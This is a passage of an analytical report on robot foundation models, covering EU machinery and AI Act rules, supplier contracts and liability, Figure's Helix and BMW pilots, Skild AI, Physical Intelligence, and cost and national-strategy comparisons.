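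The United States has no equivalent approval step before a company sells an industrial robot. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no specific standard for robots, but it enforces employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe and rules on matters such as machine guards and cutting the power during maintenance. The American standard R15.06 adopts ISO 10218 and is voluntary, although customers often ask for it. A manufacturer that designs an arm to ISO 10218 can therefore use much of the same engineering evidence in the EU and the United States.

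### One arm, three versions

This section applies the European rules to three versions of the arm beside the walkway, all with a frozen model. In the first two, a laser scanner detects people and a conventional safety controller stops the arm. In the third, the factory removes the scanner and relies on the model to steer the arm around people.

| | Narrow in-house policy, separate safety controller | Supplied VLA, same safety controller | Supplied VLA relied on to avoid people |
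|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model perform a safety function? | No | No | Yes |
| Who assesses the robot? | Its manufacturer | Its manufacturer | A notified body assesses the model if it counts as self-evolving |
| High-risk under the AI Act? | No | No | Yes, if the law requires the notified body |
| Hardest thing to show | The policy won't drop or throw parts | The same, for every permitted instruction and model version | The model detects and avoids people reliably enough |

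The first version is the simplest. The factory built the robot for itself, so the factory is the manufacturer. It has to assess what happens if the policy makes a bad movement, but it doesn't have to prove that the policy is always right. It could deal with dropped parts by using a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails.

Replacing the policy with a VLA leaves the legal route unchanged, because the scanner and the controller still protect people, but it makes the risk assessment longer. For example, the manufacturer has to consider that someone might tell the arm to pick up a cutting tool, if that is reasonably foreseeable. The manufacturer could limit the robot to a short list of instructions, which would remove much of the extra work but also some of the reason for buying a VLA.

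The third version is far harder to assess, even if the law lets the manufacturer do the assessment. As with Digit's learned detector, neither trials alone nor a proof could realistically show that the model detects people reliably enough. A good success rate at picking parts would not help, because it doesn't measure how often the model fails to detect a person.

A small in-house network that replaced the scanner would face the same problem. The legal burden therefore depends largely on whether people rely on the model for their safety, and much less on its size or who trained it.

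### What the integrator needs from the supplier

A company that trained its own policy has the training data, test results and earlier versions. An integrator that buys a VLA may have only online access to the model and a short fact sheet, but it still signs the declaration of conformity for the finished robot.

The Omnibus strengthened the AI Act's rules on this relationship. Under the revised Article 25, a high-risk system's provider and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. In some cases, the original provider must also disclose known ways its system fails. However, Article 25 no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission is not required to carry it over into the Machinery Regulation. Unless the Commission adds a similar duty, a robot integrator will have to negotiate this access itself, and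 a small integrator has little leverage over Google.

Another part of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. That should help an integrator using Gemini or Claude, but a VLA made only for robots might not count as general-purpose.

The contract should cover at least the model's known failures, access for testing, notice of updates, and the right to keep an old version. It should also state what the integrator may use the model for. Google's terms for Gemini Robotics ER 2 exclude safety-critical applications, so an integrator that used it for the third version would break the contract as well as take on the safety risk.

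If a robot injures someone, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive determines who may have to pay. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI models, as a product. The injured person can claim against the robot's manufacturer without proving negligence, but has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. If a defective model was the cause, its supplier can be liable too. The two companies can divide the cost by contract, but the contract can't take away the injured person's right to claim. A supplier that controls updates remains responsible for defects the updates introduce.

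It may be hard to establish whose part was defective. If the arm swings a metal bar into someone on the walkway, the supplier could say that the integrator put the scanner in the wrong place, and the integrator could blame the VLA's movement. A log of the model version, its commands and the scanner's signals would help settle this. The lack of official standards adds to the uncertainty. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science and technology until official standards appear. An integrator that ignored published evidence of a VLA's weaknesses would find it hard to defend itself.

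### Compliance costs and open markets

Manufacturers argue that European rules make them less competitive, especially when two laws require similar evidence. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) reports that Siemens and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML lobbied against double regulation of machinery, and that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally pushed for the exemption. The German occupational-safety body KAN writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change remained contentious for a long time.

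The Omnibus's preamble supports part of the industry's case, stating that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. Fixed costs also burden small companies most. For example, a hypothetical €200,000 independent assessment would add €4,000 to the cost of each robot for a company selling 50, and €40 for one selling 5,000. The Machinery Regulation requires notified bodies to consider smaller companies' needs when setting fees but doesn't cap them.

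Common rules also save money. Once a robot complies with the Machinery Regulation, no member state can block its sale on grounds that the regulation covers. Separate national rules can be expensive. According to the European Commission's minutes, mobile machinery that travels on public roads came under 27 national regimes, which the EU is now replacing with one set of technical requirements. A robot start-up would have similar trouble if every country had its own test for learned safety functions.

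Both arguments have merit, but they concern different costs. Removing duplicate paperwork saves money without making robots less safe. Testing whether a model reliably avoids people is expensive too, but a careful factory owner would want that evidence even if no law required it. The integrator can avoid much of the testing cost by keeping the scanner.

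## Cost and competition: Figure, Skild AI and Physical Intelligence

An integrator that rents a model depends on its supplier for test results and for access to the model and its old versions. A robot maker can avoid this dependence by training its own model, which is expensive, or by downloading one and adapting it. Three American companies represent the main choices. Figure builds humanoids and the general model that controls them. Skild AI sells one model for many makes of robot. Physical Intelligence trains general models and publishes the weights of some of them.

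Investors have put large sums into Figure, Skild AI and Physical Intelligence. The amounts below come from The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025), VerWey and Jayaraj, except for Figure's 2025 round, which the company announced.

| Company | Date | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Early 2024 | $675 million, at a valuation of $2.6 billion |
| Figure | September 2025 | Over $1 billion, at a valuation of $39 billion |
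| Skild AI | 2024 | $300 million |
| Skild AI | 2025 | $500 million |
| Skild AI | By June 2026 | $1.4 billion |
| Physical Intelligence | 2024 | $400 million |
| Physical Intelligence | June 2026 | Reportedly in talks for $1 billion, at a valuation above $11 billion |

These sums reflect what investors expect and are weak evidence of what the robots can do today. In the five years before VerWey's report, warehouse robotics companies raised about $20.5 billion, compared with about $4.6 billion for humanoid companies.

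### Figure's break with OpenAI

Figure, which is being sued by its former head of product safety, used OpenAI's models for its robots' speech and vision until February 2025, when it ended the collaboration even though OpenAI was a major investor. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, said the company couldn't outsource its AI for the same reason it couldn't outsource its hardware. He also said that language models were becoming interchangeable and were now the smallest part of the problem, while fast control of a robot's body was much harder. The Decoder notes that OpenAI was rebuilding its own robotics team at the time, so the two companies might have become competitors anyway.

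Later that month Figure unveiled its own model, which Figure's *Helix* describes as a VLA with two parts. System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, condenses the camera images and the instruction into a list of numbers seven to nine times a second. System 1, with 80 million parameters, combines that list with fresh images and outputs 200 commands a second for the head, torso, wrists and individual fingers. System 1 can therefore correct a grasp about 25 times before System 2 updates the list. Each part has its own graphics chip inside the robot. During training, Figure added a delay between the two parts to match the delay when the robot is running, so System 1 learned to work with slightly old information.

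π0.5 writes its next subtask in words, which an engineer can read in a log. Helix's list of numbers can carry details that a short phrase would leave out, but an engineer can't read it directly.

Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of remotely controlled robot work, less than a third of the data behind Toyota's pretrained model. A separate AI model generated an instruction for each recording. The company reports that its robots then picked up thousands of unfamiliar household objects, but it gives no success rate.

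Helix's System 2 started as an open-weight model that someone else had pretrained on internet data, so Adcock overstated Figure's role in Helix when he said its models were "built entirely in-house". About 99% of Helix's parameters come from that model, although Figure then trained both parts of Helix together. Figure is still less dependent than it would be if it rented a model from OpenAI, because nobody can withdraw a model it has already downloaded.

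Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that also replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ with a network called System 0, which keeps the robot's whole body balanced and coordinated. Figure trained the network on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and with reinforcement learning in simulation. The robot may well move more naturally as a result, and nobody has to maintain that code. But engineers could inspect the code line by line, whereas they have to rely mostly on testing to check the network.

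### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure's best-documented work is at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its Figure 02 robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours during an 11-month deployment.

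The robots didn't work on the line for all of those months. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March 2025, a Figure robot at the plant only practised during off-hours. In February, Adcock had said that a "fleet" of Figure robots was already at work. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the pilot used two robots. The 1,250 hours amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot.

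Figure published three targets: a cycle time of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and no human interventions. It did not publish the rates it achieved, but the totals allow a rough estimate of cycle time. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make about 30,000 cycles, so the robots averaged about 150 seconds of running time per cycle. They might have spent the extra time waiting for the line, but the totals don't show that they met the 84-second target.

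Figure's account of this work doesn't mention Helix. It describes a single pick-and-place job, with hand-eye coordination software and calibration tools developed for it. The deployment is evidence that a humanoid can do one factory job for months, but it is weak evidence for a general model.

BMW is now testing the newer Figure 03 on a second job, this time with Helix 02. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot puts them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The containers shift in transit, so the robot has to correct its movements. BMW told Automotive Logistics in *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* that the aim for now is to validate the application and gather experience. It gave no target for the number of robots.

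### Skild AI: one model for many robots

Skild doesn't have to persuade a factory to replace its machines. VerWey estimates that the established manufacturers ABB, FANUC, Yaskawa and KUKA together hold about 75% of the market for industrial robots. A company whose model worked on all their robot arms could reach far more customers than one that had to build every robot itself.

Using one model on different robots is technically difficult because the same command moves each robot differently. Some models for multiple robots receive a description of the machine, such as the lengths of its links and the limits of its joints. That gives the policy a better starting point, but Jayaraj warns that no description covers everything. For example, a movement made to recover from an error can put the robot in a state that nobody measured.

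According to a Reuters report that Jayaraj cites, Skild's model is to run on Foxconn assembly lines in Houston that build racks of NVIDIA servers. NVIDIA has also described Skild's work with ABB and with Universal Robots, which makes smaller arms. Working across several manufacturers' robots would test Skild's claim much better than one production line. So far, the Foxconn deployment has only been announced, and no success rates or costs have been published. Foxconn's earlier plans also justify some caution, since VerWey recalls that in 2011 it announced a million robots for its factories by 2014, and that by 2016 it had installed 40,000.

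### Physical Intelligence: models to download

Physical Intelligence's openpi repository lets other companies download and run some of its models without asking permission. The computing needs are modest, even for fine-tuning. According to Jayaraj, fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, takes 22.5 gigabytes of graphics memory, less than a third of what full fine-tuning takes. A high-end consumer graphics card has enough memory for this.

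The user does the rest, which includes recording demonstrations on the robot, matching the model's outputs to its joints and gripper, fine-tuning the model and testing the result on the actual machine. The robot then needs safety functions and someone who can diagnose faults that appear weeks after the acceptance test, such as dropping parts. Jayaraj proposes a sensible test of whether open models are ready for industry, which is whether a company can do all this without help from the model's developers.

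A company that publishes its model's weights gives up potential income, since users don't have to pay for each robot, but publishing can make its software the one that engineers learn first. VerWey sees this motive in NVIDIA's and Meta's open models, and says to watch whether the openness continues as the industry matures. A supplier can stop publishing new models at any time.

### The argument for sharing data

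Supporters of foundation models argue that data from one task improve performance on others, so each new task costs less. They also argue that the company with the most robots gathers the most data, which extends its lead.

Recent results support the claim about performance, at least on average. In September 2026 Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that the robots had never seen. The jobs were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a success rate of 56%, compared with 9% for a version that had the same task-specific training but no pretraining on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people at work. The comparison is Figure's own, but the gap is very large and Figure held the other training conditions constant.

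Data from one source can also make data from another more useful. Physical Intelligence compared how its models represent robot recordings and videos of people. With little or no pretraining, the models represented the two as unrelated. After pretraining on more, and more varied, robot data, they represented similar actions by people and robots in similar ways. Training these models on human videos then nearly doubled their performance in situations that only those videos covered.

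None of this means that every task improves, as Toyota's cup task showed.

Toyota's trial is also good evidence that pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations a new task needs, but demonstrations are only part of the cost. For the first Figure pilot, BMW also added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage. Figure's move from sheet metal to sorting parts would be a good test of whether the second job costs less than the first, if Figure published the hours its engineers spent on each.

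The claim that the leader pulls ahead is the weakest, though Figure is gathering data quickly. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves cooking, cleaning or working in shops and factories. The app receives 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. At that rate, a week of uploads matches one investment firm's estimate of all the robot manipulation data in the world, about 300,000 hours. However, Figure discards some of the video because it is poor quality, fraudulent or duplicated, and human video doesn't include the robot's motor commands. Figure's *Project Go-Big* also describes a data partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes.

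But almost none of this data comes from robots at work. Figure pays people for it, so a rival with enough money could do the same without selling any robots. Generalist has already built a model on recordings from wearable devices, and NVIDIA pretrained one of its models on more than 20,000 hours of first-person video. A large working fleet does supply a record of how robots fail and recover, which these recordings lack. Whether a supplier may use that record depends on its customers.

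### Goldberg's data gap and Brooks's sense of touch

Two well-known roboticists argued in 2025 that collecting more of the same kinds of data would not be enough. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, made his case in *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics*, published in *Science Robotics*. A person would need roughly 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and no comparable dataset exists for robots. Goldberg doubts that simulation, internet video or remote control will close the gap soon. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work. Amazon did this with Robin. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting robots, so he has a commercial stake in the approach.

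Figure plans to collect far more data. At its current rate of 4.9 years of video a day, Index would take about 56 years to reach 100,000 years of video. Figure says it is on a path to 100 times that volume, which would cut the time to about seven months. The comparison is crude because an hour of someone washing dishes isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but collecting enough human video no longer looks impossible.

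Apple's experiment challenges Goldberg's argument in a different way. Its general model controlled an arm well without training on any of the tasks, so a model can learn some of what a robot needs from data unrelated to robots. But the model was far too slow for a warehouse, where Goldberg's advice is most useful.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, has a more specific objection. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human dexterity depends on touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a video of someone buttoning a shirt records nothing of what they feel, so more video would not give a robot the information it needs. Brooks's own company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots.

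Later results partly undercut Brooks's argument. Helix 2.5 learned a lot from human recordings, and its tasks include folding towels and making beds, which both require handling soft material. Figure has also accepted some of Brooks's premise, because Figure 03 has touch sensors in its fingers and cameras in its palms, which the company says let the robot pick out individual pills. However, Brooks was writing about near-human dexterity, and a robot that fails to finish 44% of its household jobs is well short of that. Video has been more useful than his essay suggests, but these results don't show whether it will be enough to reach that level.

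### What a factory pays for

BMW's targets are a good guide to what an industrial customer wants. At one cycle every 84 seconds, a robot completes about 430 cycles in a ten-hour shift. At a 99% success rate, it would still misplace a part in about four of them. If it failed as often as Helix 2.5 did in the homes, it would fail in nearly 190. The jobs are very different, but the comparison illustrates why a factory may prefer a policy that does one job with 99.5% success to one that does fifty jobs with 90% success.

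Generality is worth more to a customer whose work keeps changing. A home robot that only folded towels would have few buyers, even if it never failed. The company 1X is taking orders for its NEO home robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, and plans to have remote staff supervise tasks the robot can't yet do alone. Any cost comparison with a simpler machine should include the remote staff's wages.

Suppliers also have trouble pooling data between customers. Jayaraj writes that each factory's process is different, contracts often forbid reuse of the data, and a fault on one line may teach little about the next. Customers have good reasons to refuse, because recordings from a robot can reveal a factory's layout and how much it produces. A company with hundreds of similar sites, such as Amazon, can pool its own data.

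Control over updates is also valuable, but a company gets it by holding the model's weights, whether the model is narrow or general. Figure decides when to change Helix, its general model, while a warehouse that rents a narrow picking service may have no say over updates.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company wants to automate the same kind of job at several sites. All the dollar amounts in this example are invented. Developing a narrow system costs $200,000 at each site. A general system costs $1.5 million once, plus $50,000 to adapt it to each site. For $n$ sites, the costs are equal when

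$$200{,}000\,n = 1{,}500{,}000 + 50{,}000\,n,$$

which gives $n = 10$. Each further site saves $150,000.

If the supplier keeps replacing the model, the company also has to retest it. If retesting costs $60,000 a site, the general system costs $110,000 a site and the saving falls to $90,000 a site. Since $1{,}500{,}000 / 90{,}000 \approx 16.7$, the general system is cheaper only with 17 or more sites. With 16 sites, it costs $3.26 million, against $3.20 million for the narrow systems.

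Other assumptions can change the answer much more. The next table varies the example, again with invented figures except for the $1 billion in the last row.

| Assumption | General system is cheaper from |
|---|---|
| Original example | 11th site |
| Retesting at $60,000 a site | 17th site |
| Retesting, plus $45,000 a site for extra errors | 34th site |
| Narrow system costs $100,000 a site after the first, no retesting | 29th site |
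| Same narrow costs, with retesting | Never |
| Downloaded model with $300,000 in initial costs, no forced retesting | 3rd site |
| Company spends $1 billion on its own model | 6,667th site |

The $45,000 for errors is based on the general system failing one percentage point more often on 5,000 attempts a day, at a dollar per failure, over three years of 300 working days each. A small difference in reliability can therefore cost almost as much as retesting.

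The original example also overstates the cost of narrow systems by assuming that each one is built from scratch. An engineer who has built one parcel-picking station can reuse much of the code and data at the next. If this halves the cost of each later site, a general system with regular retesting always costs more in total, because it costs more both at the start and at each new site.

Judging by published costs, the initial $1.5 million input is far too low for a company that wants its own leading model. Figure has paid $15 million to the people who film themselves for Index, and has committed more than $1 billion to data and computing over 12 months. It has to spread that cost over thousands of sites or homes, so it needs a model that does many jobs. For a company that downloads a model, $1.5 million may be too high, because the graphics hardware for fine-tuning costs a small fraction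 of that and engineers' time is likely to be the main expense.

The cost of adapting a general model to a site depends on the standard the model has to meet. Collecting ten hours of data, as Siemens did for its packing station, could cost $50,000 or less, but barriers, safety equipment and acceptance tests could easily cost more than that.

The 3,000-run retest described earlier takes 150 hours. If a technician and a robot together cost $100 an hour, also an invented figure, one full retest costs $15,000, and $60,000 pays for four. If the model is replaced twice a year, the pace Google planned for its embodied reasoning model in 2026, the $60,000 would last about two years.

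The $200,000 for a narrow system is the hardest to check, because companies rarely publish such costs. Figure says that teaching a robot one behaviour by older methods takes either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations, but doesn't put a price on either. But ACT has learned some precise tasks from far fewer demonstrations.

Hardware may affect cost more than the choice of model does. VerWey puts the price of an industrial robot at $20,000 to $150,000 and that of a humanoid at $50,000 to $500,000. Figure 03 works for four to five hours before it has to recharge, so a station that runs all day needs two. If a fixed arm can do the job, the money saved on robots could pay for a narrow policy.

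### National robot models

Governments increasingly treat robot AI as a strategic industry. In *Robots Made in America*, Robbins (2026) told a US House subcommittee in April 2026 that leading in software would not be enough. Robbins heads AUVSI, a trade association for makers of robots and uncrewed vehicles. He argued that each robot at work produces data and experience that improve the next one, so the country that installs the most robots gains a growing advantage. The United States added 37,587 industrial robots in 2023, less than a seventh of China's 276,288. Only 8.3% of American manufacturers use robots.

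This is the argument about the leader's data applied to countries, and it has the same weakness. Most industrial robots repeat programmed motions, and an arm that makes the same weld all day produces little data that would help another robot pack a bag. The number of installed robots is better evidence of manufacturing experience and demand for parts, and China does lead in those. Robbins's members would benefit from the subsidies and the limits on Chinese robots that he asked for. His warning about suppliers with permanent remote access to a factory's robots is sound, but it applies to any supplier, including American ones.

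VerWey describes a more even distribution of strengths. American companies had an early lead in robot models, and the United States has attracted about half of the world's investment in robotics since 2018, compared with about a quarter for China. He cautions that the investment total is probably inflated. Companies in Asia and Europe make most of the important components, and no country has a complete supply chain.

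South Korea has about one industrial robot for every ten manufacturing employees, the highest ratio of any country, and is trying to develop its own model. In April 2025 its trade ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance, which includes about 40 companies, universities and research institutes. One of the alliance's goals is to develop a common AI model for robots by 2028, which Korean manufacturers could build into their own machines. Sharing the initial cost makes sense for companies that can't spend as much as Figure, and a domestic supplier might give them more say over updates. Each manufacturer would still have to adapt the model and test it on the job.

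A country doesn't need a general model to keep control of its robots, though. A Korean factory that trains a narrow policy on its own data already owns the result, and so does one that downloads an American model and keeps a copy. Neither a domestic model nor a narrow one would remove the dependence on foreign parts. The Japanese company Harmonic Drive Systems has about 80% of the world market for the type of precision gear it makes for robot joints.
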